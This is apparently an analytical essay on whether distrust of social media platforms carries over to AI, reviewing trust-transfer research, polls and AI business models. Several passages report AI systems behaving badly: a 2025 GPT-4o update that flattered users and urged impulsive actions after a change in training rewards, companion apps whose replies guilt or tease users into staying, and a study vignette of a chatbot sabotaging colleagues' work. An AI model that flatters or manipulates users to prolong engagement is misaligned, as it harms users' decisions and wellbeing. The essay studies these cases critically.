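The 2023 jump in concern about AI poses another problem for the spillover claim, because opinion of technology companies improved slightly between October 2022 and January 2024. A fresh loss of trust therefore can't explain the jump. Supporters of the claim have to argue that people already distrusted the companies but didn't connect that distrust with AI until ChatGPT appeared. That's plausible, because AI had mostly worked in the background of other products. However, ChatGPT came from OpenAI, which had never run a social network. It also gave people new reasons to worry about AI itself, such as the threat to their jobs, and these could have produced the same jump even without any distrust of companies like Facebook.

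The 2026 decline in trust in businesses' use of AI is also hard to attribute to platforms. A Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in March, and by May Gallup was recording four points less trust than a year before. But the share of Americans who thought businesses had a positive effect on people's lives fell just as much over that year, from 65% to 61%, after four years of gains. Trust in businesses' use of AI had also improved during those gains. Distrust of the federal government rose from 69% to 74%, according to Bentley University. A general loss of trust could explain the fall in trust in businesses' use of AI, though it explains less of the eight-point rise in the share who think AI does more harm than good.

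National totals also can't show whether the people who became worried about AI in 2023 were the ones who already distrusted platforms. Alberto, who collected dozens of polls, lists which attitude drives the other among the unknowns. Pew may already have data that would help, because it has asked members of its American Trends Panel, who answer its surveys repeatedly, about both technology companies and AI. An analyst could check whether members who thought badly of technology companies in October 2022 were more likely than others to become worried about AI by the following summer, using those who took part in the relevant surveys.

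## By what psychological processes could distrust pass from platforms to AI?

Pew's panel data couldn't show why people who distrust technology companies might come to distrust AI. Psychologists and marketing researchers have described several processes that might connect the two attitudes, which differ in what would strengthen or break the connection. Some involve reasoning from one company to another, while others depend mainly on a feeling, a judgement about values or a run of news coverage.

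### Reasoning from one company to another

Katherine Stewart, an information systems researcher, described one such process in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (2003). She asked how an unfamiliar online shop could win customers' trust. Suppose a shopper trusts a well-known website and finds a link there to the shop. The shopper has no evidence about the shop itself, so she relies on its connection to the site. The more the two seem to belong together, because they are alike or appear to do business with each other, the more of her trust passes to the shop.

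Distrust could pass in the same way. A man who distrusts Facebook and learns that its owner, Meta, also makes a chatbot needs no further connection to distrust the chatbot. To distrust OpenAI for the same reason, he has to see some link between OpenAI and Facebook, such as a similar way of making money. The process also depends on ignorance, since the shopper relies on the link only because she knows nothing else about the shop. Distrust carried over from platforms should therefore have mattered most in 2023, when few people had much experience of chatbots, and faded as they gained more. Pew's figures for concern about AI show no such decline, though people may have found new reasons for concern since then.

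Research on brand scandals draws on a theory that was originally about questionnaires. In 1988 Jack Feldman and John Lynch proposed that people often form an opinion only when someone asks for it, using whatever comes to mind. An earlier answer influences a later one if it is accessible, meaning that it comes to mind easily, and diagnostic, meaning that it seems to bear on the new question better than the other things that come to mind. Roehm and Tybout (2006), in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*, ran three experiments on when a scandal at one company damages others. In terms of Feldman and Lynch's theory, it happens roughly like this:

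1. A person hears that a company has done something wrong.
2. Later she has to judge a second company, and the scandal comes to mind.
3. She either takes the scandal as evidence about the second company or dismisses it as irrelevant.
4. If she takes it as evidence, her opinion of the second company falls, even though she has learned nothing new about it.

According to the summary of this research in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), a scandal spreads to other companies if the company at fault is typical of its industry or the fault concerns something typical of the industry. For example, a scandal about the meat in Burger King's hamburgers can lower people's opinion of Wendy's.

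On this account, some complaints about platforms should carry over to AI more easily than others. Facebook's failure to protect personal data in the Cambridge Analytica affair seems relevant to chatbots, because people type private information into them. The complaint that social media puts teenagers in touch with dangerous strangers seems less relevant, because chatbot users are talking to a program rather than to other people.

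Feldman and Lynch's original point also matters for polls. Asking about Facebook just before a question about AI puts Facebook in respondents' minds, and may create the link that the poll is meant to detect.

Car recalls provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, Borah and Tellis followed online complaints about 48 car models from four brands during a series of recalls, and found that complaints about one model led to more complaints about others. The American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press* (2017) reports that a 1% rise in concerns about one model cost a rival model about $3.8 million a month in sales. Spillover was most likely with a dominant brand, between brands from the same country, and between models with the same name. Apologetic advertising could make things worse by drawing more attention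 to the recall. Facebook and Google are dominant American companies, so by analogy their troubles should hurt American AI developers more than Chinese or European ones.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the similarity a person sees. Suppose a woman thinks that a firm with a platform's incentives, one that earns more the longer people stay, will exploit its users with probability 0.8. For any other firm, she puts the probability at 0.3. She doesn't know which sort of firm a certain AI developer is, so she averages the two figures, weighting them by how likely she thinks it is that the developer shares the platforms' incentives. If she puts that likelihood at 0.7, she expects exploitation with probability

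0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65.

If she puts it at 0.2, the result is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40.

She thinks equally badly of platforms in both cases. Only the similarity has changed, and that is enough to turn "probably not" into "probably".

If a new scandal raises her figure for platforms from 0.8 to 0.9, her expectation for the AI developer rises by 0.07 in the first case and by 0.02 in the second. In this example, spillover is proportional to the similarity she sees.

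Her neighbour, who distrusts everybody, puts the probability of exploitation at 0.8 for both kinds of firm, so his estimate for the AI developer is 0.8 however much it resembles Facebook. If the woman put the probability of that resemblance at 0.9, her own estimate would be 0.75, and a poll could hardly distinguish her from him. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to vary how similar the developer looked to Facebook and see whose opinion changed.

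The example shows why strong distrust of Facebook need not produce much distrust of AI, although few people make such calculations, and two companies can seem alike for reasons other than their incentives.

### When a scandal helps a rival instead

For customers who leave a disgraced company, its closest competitor is often the obvious choice. Chang and Rim (2026), in *Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover*, describe research by Naumovska and Lavie in which a scandal harmed other companies more when their markets overlapped more with the offender's. But beyond a certain point, gains to competitors began to outweigh the harm. We therefore can't predict from similarity alone whether a rival will suffer or benefit.

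Lyft gained customers from a backlash against Uber in 2017, although the two companies offer almost the same service. *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects* (Arway, 2019) recounts how New York taxi drivers called a strike to protest President Trump's restrictions on immigration, and Uber announced that it had switched off its higher peak prices at JFK airport. Many customers thought this undermined the strike, deleted the app and moved to Lyft, which promised $1 million to the American Civil Liberties Union. Uber's conduct during one protest was poor evidence about ride-hailing apps in general.

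Chang and Rim think the direction of spillover depends on what people blame for a crisis. Other companies suffer if people see the crisis as a sign of something wrong with the whole industry, which Chang and Rim call systemic attribution, and are safer if people see it as peculiar to one company. In two experiments, one on a crisis of integrity and one on a crisis of capability, they varied the company's history of crises and how common such crises were among its competitors. Spillover was weaker when the company had a history of crises, because people were less inclined to blame the industry, and stronger when similar crises were common among competitors.

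Facebook's long run of scandals might protect other companies from distrust if people conclude that the trouble lies with Facebook itself or with Mark Zuckerberg. But critics have made similar complaints about YouTube and other platforms, and in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against both Meta and YouTube, which gave people a reason to blame how the industry designs its products. Two people who distrust Facebook equally may expect quite different things of OpenAI, depending on whether they blame Facebook's chief executive or its business model.

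A scandal can thus change how similar a person thinks AI developers are to platforms, as well as her opinion of platforms. Suppose a scandal at Facebook leads the woman in the worked example to raise her figure for platforms from 0.8 to 0.9, but also convinces her that Facebook is unusual. She then lowers her probability that the AI developer shares Facebook's incentives from 0.7 to 0.5. Her expectation of exploitation by the developer falls from 0.65 to 0.60, even though her opinion of platforms has worsened.

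### Feelings and values

Paul Slovic and colleagues argue that people often judge a risk by how they feel about its source, which they call the affect heuristic. Someone who thinks of nuclear power, for example, first has a good or bad feeling about it, then judges both its risks and its benefits by that feeling. As a result, people tend to rate technologies they dislike as both dangerous and useless, although many dangerous things are very useful. In an experiment that Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues published in 2000, telling people that a technology had large benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risks, even though they had heard nothing new about those risks. The link between the two judgements was also stronger when people had to answer quickly.

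The affect heuristic could carry distrust from Facebook to AI if AI evokes the same feeling that Facebook does. A familiar logo or the phrase "Big Tech" might be enough to evoke it, even in someone who doesn't believe that the companies have anything important in common.

If people distrust AI because of what they believe about platforms' motives, they should mainly rate AI developers lower for honesty and good will. A general bad feeling carried over from platforms should lower every rating, including how useful people think chatbots are. Many Americans use chatbots while calling AI bad for society, which suggests that a general bad feeling isn't the whole explanation.

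Most people can't assess a complicated technology, so they have to rely on whoever is in charge of it. According to Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich, a person decides which values matter in the case at hand, such as protecting children or making a profit, and then judges whether the people in charge share her priorities. If they seem to, she trusts them, and this trust makes the technology look safer and more beneficial. In a study published in 2000, Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked students about 25 hazards. Trust in the people responsible went with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit, but only for hazards that the students knew little about. The study was correlational, so it can't show that trust came first.

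Even if distrust of Facebook spreads to OpenAI, the research on brands doesn't explain why it would then spread to AI itself. Siegrist and Cvetkovich's theory offers a reason, which is that people who can't judge the technology have to judge its makers instead. This should happen less among people who understand AI well, because they can assess the technology without relying on the companies' good intentions.

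When people base trust on shared values, the same conduct can also lower one person's trust and raise another's. A platform that removes posts criticising vaccines may look responsible to a Democrat and censorious to a Republican. If both then judge an AI developer by its resemblance to that platform, they will reach opposite conclusions. An average across the whole public could therefore hide a good deal of both trust and distrust passing from platforms to AI.

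### How news coverage can enlarge a risk

Roger Kasperson and colleagues wanted to explain why some accidents that hurt few people cause great alarm, while much larger risks attract little notice. Their framework, which they published in 1988, is called the social amplification of risk, and it follows an event through society:

1. Something goes wrong, such as a leak at a chemical plant.
2. Journalists, scientists, campaigners, officials and friends pass on the news. Each of them selects some details and interprets them, which can make the risk seem larger or smaller.
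3. People respond, for example by protesting, avoiding a product or demanding new laws.
4. The effects spread outward from the people directly harmed to the company, then to its industry, and sometimes to other technologies.

The classic case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, which caused no known deaths but damaged the reputation of nuclear power far beyond that one plant.

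Some of the people who explained social media to the public now explain AI. Tristan Harris, who criticised YouTube's recommendations in 2018, was warning by 2023 that society was about to repeat the mistakes of social media with AI. Someone who has never opened a Facebook account can pick up the comparison from him, so people could extend distrust of platforms to AI without having used the platforms themselves.

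If distrust spreads this way, comparing individuals is a poor way to detect it. News coverage that ties AI to Facebook may lower opinion of AI just as much among people who like Facebook as among people who don't. Platforms would then have made everyone more worried about AI, but a survey would show no relationship between the two attitudes.

The framework's weakness is that it fits almost any outcome. Each person who passes on the news can make a risk seem larger or smaller, so the framework is much better at describing what happened after an event than at predicting what will happen after the next one.

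### Do people judge all AI by one system?

Longoni and colleagues ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. Researchers preregister a study by recording their plans before they collect the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. In a typical study of theirs, half of the participants read a news story about an algorithm that had made a harmful mistake, and the rest read the same story with a person in the algorithm's place.

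One story was about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care in Arkansas was cut from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or another person was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was also about half a point in a sample matched to the US population and in a sample of people who had trained or worked in technology.

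The researchers call this algorithmic transference. They explain it by the well-known finding that people see outsiders as more alike than members of their own group, and suggest that everyone sees algorithms as outsiders. In a second experiment, participants rated algorithms that calculate unemployment benefits as more alike than people who do the same job (5.60 versus 4.46). This difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected failures. The effect was just as strong among participants who scored higher on a 16-question test of their knowledge of AI and algorithms.

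Longoni and colleagues then tried to remove the effect by telling some participants that states use different contractors, so the algorithms had little in common. These participants rated the second algorithm's likelihood of failure at 4.64, compared with 5.28 among participants who weren't told this. The lower rating was no longer reliably higher than the 4.45 that others gave a second person. The effect also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a human who made the final decision.

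These results fit the worked example, because less distrust passed on when people saw less similarity. But the information about contractors stated that the algorithms would be hard to group together, which came close to giving participants the answer. Also, every group in the main studies read about a failure, so the studies show that people expected more mistakes from a second algorithm than from a second person, but not how much the news had changed anyone's expectations.

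In one study, participants who felt uneasy about new technology showed a larger effect, while those with low unease scores showed no reliable effect. This gives a hint about people who already dislike technology companies, because the score partly reflects distrust of companies. One of the five statements used to measure unease was that new technology makes it too easy for "governments and companies to spy on people". But the other four were about other things, such as technology failing at the worst moment, and the result is only a correlation.

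In another study, participants read about wrong benefit calculations and then rated the chance of the same failure at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. They mostly attributed the brand's error to people, which may be why they generalised less from it. Facebook is both a brand and the owner of a famous algorithm, so people may generalise more from its failures when they have the algorithm in mind than when they have the brand in mind.

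Wrong calculations are failures of competence, but much distrust of platforms concerns their motives. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied deliberate wrongdoing. In their first study, 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind and disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it followed normal procedure. Participants rated how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally.

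The second study, with 684 participants, made the assistant less similar to its group. Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs or all humans instead of chatbot or human assistants. They also had every participant rate both groups, which drew attention to the contrast between them. The table shows the average ratings of each group on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher means more likely to act immorally.

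| Group judged | After normal conduct | After wrongdoing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first study) | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants (first study) | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general (second study) | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general (second study) | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In Manoli and colleagues' first study, people generalised from one assistant to the rest whether it was a chatbot or a human, and the size of this spillover did not differ reliably between the two. When the researchers made the assistant less similar to the rest of its group, spillover to humans vanished but spillover to AIs barely weakened. Participants also thought AIs in general deserved less moral concern after the assistant, Ezal, committed sabotage.

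This seems at odds with the study in which information about different contractors removed the effect. The likely reason is that nothing in the second study told participants that AI systems differ from one another. A name made Ezal more of an individual, but people could still believe that AIs are much the same. Manoli and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. They also made all three changes at once, so it's unclear which one stopped people from generalising about humans.

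Another possible explanation is that participants knew less about AIs than about humans, so they had more to learn from a single case. They already thought humans quite capable of immorality, as the rating of 4.05 shows, so one more human saboteur would have changed their view little. The phrase "double standard" can also mislead, because even after the sabotage, participants rated AIs in general as less likely to act immorally than humans in general.

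### Does the algorithm or the company take the blame?

Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found what looks like the opposite of algorithmic transference. In eight experiments, people generally thought less badly of a company when an algorithm had made a harmful mistake than when its staff had. One experiment was about an electronics company whose advert for a charity appeal referred to the "Chinese virus". Participants could give part of their 150-cent payment to the World Health Organization through the company. Those who had read that an algorithm designed the advert gave 21 cents on average, compared with 8 cents among those who had read that managers did.

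Srinivasan and Abi suggest that people see an algorithm as less able than a person to form intentions and act on them, so they hold it less responsible for the harm, and the company suffers less. A separate test found no reliable difference between companies that used algorithms and those that used people when nothing had gone wrong.

The two sets of results are compatible because Srinivasan and Abi asked about the company that had made the mistake, while Longoni and colleagues asked about a different algorithm. A driver who blames the computer for faulty cruise control may forgive Fiat Chrysler but trust other carmakers' computers less.

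This leniency also had limits. The table shows each organisation's average rating in the five experiments that measured attitudes. Higher ratings are better.

| What went wrong | Algorithm at fault | People at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cruise control in Fiat Chrysler cars | 4.59 | 4.17 |
| Investment losses | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| Investment losses, algorithm called "Charles" | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Offensive posts in Twitter timelines | 4.76 | 4.20 |
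| Offensive posts in Twitter timelines, algorithm that learns from data | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| University admissions, error over test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| University admissions, error over personality | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Unsuitable clothes, no interaction with customer | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| Unsuitable clothes, chosen together with customer | 3.41 | 3.48 |

People stopped being lenient when the algorithm had a human name, learned from data or interacted with the customer. When an algorithm made a mistake in judging applicants' personalities, people were harsher on the university than when its staff made the same mistake. Chatbots learn from data, hold conversations, give advice on matters of taste and character, and sometimes have human names, so an AI developer whose chatbot does harm probably can't expect much leniency. Still, several of these differences were only narrowly statistically significant,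 and Srinivasan and Abi had preregistered just two of the eight experiments.

The two teams also got different results for human oversight. Longoni and colleagues found that people expected fewer errors from an algorithm when a person made the final decision. In another experiment, Srinivasan and Abi told participants how Fiat Chrysler would respond to a mistake by its algorithm. Those who read that managers would supervise it more closely rated the brand 4.13, while those who read that there would be more technological supervision rated it 4.71. Perhaps reading about managers reminded participants that someone should already have been supervising the algorithm.

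How distrust passes from platforms to AI therefore depends partly on whom people blame for what appears in their feeds. A user who blames "the algorithm" may blame Facebook a little less and become more suspicious of other algorithms, including chatbots. Another user may blame the executives who decided how much weight a comment should carry in the ranking. That user has less reason to suspect algorithms in general and more reason to ask who runs OpenAI and how it makes money.

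### The step from platforms to AI

These experiments test whether people's judgments carry over from one AI system to another, from one brand to another, or from an algorithm to the company that used it. None of them tests the step the spillover claim depends on, in which people learn about a social media company's conduct and then judge an AI developer or AI itself. Experiments that remind people of social media, or that ask about named AI companies, come closer to testing this.

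These results may not carry over to platforms and AI. Participants in the studies compared things that were obviously of the same kind, such as two programs calculating the same benefits. Facebook and ChatGPT are less obviously alike. Facebook shows people other users' posts and earns its money from advertising, while ChatGPT writes its own answers and has drawn much of its income from subscriptions. A person might consider both to be "tech", or might never think of one when using the other.

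Srinivasan and Abi's Twitter experiment did not test whether distrust passes from platforms to AI, but it could have with small additions. Participants read about a platform whose algorithm had shown people offensive posts, and then rated Twitter. If they had also rated another company's chatbot and said how much they thought the two companies had in common, the experiment would have measured both the spillover and the perceived similarity that is supposed to determine it.

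## Do people expect AI products to be designed for engagement, as social media was?

Few people know how OpenAI trains ChatGPT, but anyone can ask how the company makes money and compare it with Facebook. Critics of AI often use that comparison to argue as follows:

1. Platform companies earned their money from attention, so they designed their services for engagement even when this harmed users.
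2. AI developers face the same pressure.
3. AI developers will therefore put engagement before their users too.

Advertising gave Facebook and YouTube a reason to keep people scrolling. Whether an AI developer faces the same pressure depends on how it earns money. Even a company under that pressure might resist it, for fear of losing customers or because the law requires it to. But people who expect AI products to be designed for engagement, as social media was, will be suspicious of chatbots before using one.

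### How AI developers earn their money

A subscriber pays the same whether she asks a chatbot five questions a month or 500, but every answer uses computing power that the company has to pay for. A developer that relies on subscriptions therefore loses money on long conversations in the short run, but in the long run it still wants people to form a habit, because daily users are less likely to cancel. Developers also charge business customers by usage, which rewards longer answers, though businesses that see the bill have a good reason to keep answers short.

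Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from usage charges and subscriptions in the first half of 2026, and nothing from advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). OpenAI began selling adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By comparison, Meta made about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, nearly all of its revenue.

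ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by then, so adverts earned OpenAI less than a dollar a year per user. A subscriber to ChatGPT Go, a cheap plan that also carries adverts, pays $96 a year at the US price. So in mid-2026, OpenAI had much more to gain from turning free users into subscribers than from showing them a few more adverts.

That could change quickly. MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026) reported that the number of ChatGPT advertisers rose from 60,000 to 100,000 in two weeks of October. Many may be spending very little, but each extra question gives OpenAI another place to put an advert, and social media feeds make money the same way.

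Google and Meta fit the critics' argument better, because they put AI into services already funded by advertising. In most countries, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant since December 2025 to help choose the adverts and posts they see. Children often meet AI on Google's search pages. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, found that 75% of 9- to 17-year-olds had come across AI summaries in search results, compared with 67% who had used a chatbot.

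AI video feeds are even more like social media. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched the Sora app, both of which let people scroll through short AI-generated videos as they would on TikTok. OpenAI said it was not optimising Sora for time spent in the feed, but platform companies had spent years refining this format to hold people's attention, so it would be understandable for viewers to compare Sora to social media.

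### Flattery without adverts

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

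OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT more flattering. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several measures, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting flattery.

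Suppose a user says she is leaving her job to sell an unpromising invention. A candid answer scores 0.9 for quality and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. If quality makes up 80% of the total score and approval 20%, the candid answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.66. If they count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. As with a social media feed, a change in the weights can favor flattery without anyone intending it.

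Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. It later called this the wrong decision.

Schneier (2026) argues in *AI Chatbots and Trust* that companies design chatbots to be sycophantic for profit, and that nothing about the technology makes them that way. He also cites an experiment in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people less willing to take responsibility for their behaviour and more certain that they were in the right. Time magazine gives the GPT-4o update as an example of a company optimising a model to keep people engaged.

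There is little evidence for that motive. ChatGPT carried no adverts in April 2025, and a thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer, not how long they kept using the product. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, mainly criticised the company's competence. He told Fortune (2025) that the flattery clearly went against OpenAI's published aims, and that it was concerning to see the company release a model whose goals were so different from the ones it intended.

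Still, the episode weakens the idea that subscriptions protect users. A company that sells no adverts can drift into pleasing people in ways that harm them, and some customers will pay for it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less effusive model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

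The strongest evidence of design for engagement in AI comes from companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or character. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six popular ones. The researchers had an AI model pose as a user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two of them judged whether each reply to the goodbye was an attempt to manipulate the user into staying. The manipulative replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, hints at a secret and claims of being hurt.

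| App | Adverts | Paid extras | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellbeing app run as a public benefit corporation. With Flourish included, the average is 31%.

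Adverts don't explain the pattern well. The two apps with the highest rates carried them, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics. All five sold extras to their users and Flourish did not. This suggests that any business that profits from repeat visits may be tempted to use such tactics, though six apps are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In May 2025, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion built for the study, then sent it a goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. Those whose companion said it had one more thing to tell them stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also prolonged the conversation. Curiosity and anger helped keep people chatting, but enjoyment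 did not. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three-quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving.

In another of their experiments, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others. People can therefore learn to distrust AI products by using them, whatever their experience of social media. If a survey found that teenagers suspected chatbots of trying to hook them, that suspicion might come as much from using Replika as from using Instagram.

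These results may not apply to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which De Freitas and colleagues left out because their makers do not market them as companions. But many people use them that way. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research centre at Elon University, found that 27% of internet-using US adults had social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. YouGov interviewed 4,268 people in May 2026 to identify these users. The centre also found that 31% of these users had consulted the chatbot on major family matters, such as whether to have children. A chatbot that flatters people or keeps the conversation going could do real damage in such decisions.

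### Have the developers kept their promises?

OpenAI has repeatedly denied that it wants to maximise the time people spend with ChatGPT. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* covered a statement from August 2025 in which the company said it wanted people to use ChatGPT when it was helpful and not otherwise. In January 2026, when it announced that it would test adverts, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) made several promises:

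- It would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.
- Adverts would not influence answers.
- Advertisers would not see conversations, and OpenAI would never sell them users' data.
- Users would always have a way to avoid adverts, including an ad-free paid plan.

The company also said that, during the test, it would not show adverts to under-18s or near topics such as health and politics. Reece (2026), a software developer and blogger, wrote on the day of the announcement that once a company makes money from adverts, "it's hard not to optimize for more ads".

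Anyone with a paid account can check that it has no adverts, but it is much harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI rewards its models or staff for longer conversations. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that the adverts had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but this was its own measure from the first weeks of a trial. In August, it still presented its principles as the basis of the business while opening that business to advertisers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. These announcements don't show whether OpenAI has kept its promise about time spent.

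In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called adverts a last resort for the company. Less than two years later, OpenAI was selling them.

Anthropic has promised to carry no adverts. Its *Claude is a space to think*, from February 2026, accepts much of the critics' argument. It argues that even adverts kept apart from a chatbot's answers would create an incentive to optimise for engagement, and that such incentives tend to grow once a company depends on the revenue. In its example of a user who can't sleep, an assistant funded by advertising has a reason to consider what it could sell him as well as what might be keeping him awake.

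The promise held at least until late October, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Rijo found no advertising tier and no sponsored answers in the filing. But nine months is a short time to judge by, and Anthropic left itself room to change course, saying it would be open about its reasons if it ever had to. Google's founders wrote in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would inevitably favour advertisers over users, and Google began selling search adverts two years later.

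People who distrust technology companies expect to be deceived, so promises like these will do little to reassure them. Years of visible restraint might do more, but AI developers have not been in business long enough to show it.

### What the public believes about motives

Pollsters ask about profit, safety and responsibility more often than about engagement. The most direct evidence on motives comes from teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Research Reveals Teens' Distrust In Tech Companies and AI-Generated Content* (January 2025) describes a nationally representative survey of 1,045 Americans aged 13 to 18. In it, 64% said tech companies could not be trusted to care about their wellbeing, and 62% doubted that the companies would put users' safety before profits.

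The same teenagers were less critical of tech companies on AI. Of the sample, 47% had little or no trust in the companies to make responsible decisions about how they use AI in their products. So at least 17% doubted that the companies cared about them but did not express that level of distrust over AI. The gap may partly reflect differences in question wording, but it suggests that many teenagers did not apply their whole opinion of the companies to AI.

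In a survey of parents in the European Union that Common Sense Media (2026) released in May, only 8% were confident that AI companies were prioritising teenagers' safety, and 14% trusted the industry to innovate responsibly on its own. Parents who weren't confident may not know what the companies do, so the announcement's phrase "near-total distrust" is too strong.

For *What kids and families think about AI across the EU*, Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues (2026) reused their earlier survey of American families. The US results, which Common Sense Media (2026) published in March, showed that both parents and children aged 12 to 17 wanted safeguards. In both the EU and the US, children were more optimistic about AI than their parents, although the children had grown up with social media.

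Many teenagers also use products whose advice they doubt. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports on a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the spring of 2025. Half distrusted AI companions' advice, and 80% put real friendships first. Younger teenagers trusted companions more than older teenagers did. The announcement compares these results with teenagers' distrust of tech companies, which is a different attitude. A teenager may ignore a companion's advice because she thinks the advice is stupid, without believing that anyone built the companion to exploit her.

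The nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 20% said it would be somewhat or very hard to stop for a month, rising to 42% of daily users. This could be a sign of dependence, as Common Sense Media suggests, or the children may simply find AI useful, since 85% of the users relied on it for help with schoolwork at least occasionally. Only 14% of all the children surveyed expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on their lives over the next few years, while 26% expected a mostly positive one and 52% expected both equally.

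Many adults distrust AI developers, but their reasons are less clear. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 Americans in February 2026, 59% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly, according to The Next Web (2026). They may have been thinking of addictive chatbots, lost jobs, or both. Answers to open-ended questions show more of people's reasoning. YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask Americans about AI, and one woman said of the companies, "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits". Her answer is close to the critics' argument, but it doesn't mention engagement, and one interview can't show how common the view is.

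In data that the Collective Intelligence Project gathered from 70 countries, many people trusted their chatbots more than the companies building AI, according to Time. They would have little reason to do so if they thought the companies had built the chatbots to exploit them. Perhaps they judge the chatbots by their answers and the companies by their reputation. If so, distrust of platforms could spread to AI developers without spreading to their chatbots.

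These results all come from ordinary polls, which didn't test whether reminding people of social media changes their opinion of AI. De Freitas and colleagues did run experiments, but they varied what a chatbot said rather than what people remembered about Facebook.

A good test would divide respondents at random into three groups, with one reading about Instagram's effects on teenagers, another about a carmaker that cheated on emissions tests, and the third reading nothing. Everyone would then say whether they expected AI companies to design chatbots to prolong use. If only the Instagram story raised that expectation, the comparison with social media would explain it, but if both stories raised it equally, general suspicion of business would be the likelier explanation. The researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage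 points between two groups. That is more people than took part in either of the 2025 Common Sense Media surveys of American children.

### Social media as a lesson for lawmakers and courts

American politicians were using social media as a warning about AI within months of ChatGPT's release. At a Senate hearing with Altman in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said Congress had failed to meet the moment on social media and had an obligation to do better on AI.

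Two months later, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution about AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and that 56% supported a federal agency to do so while 14% did not. Axios presented the poll as an example of slowly eroding trust in tech companies. But a single poll can't show a change over time, and people may admire a company without wanting it to regulate itself.

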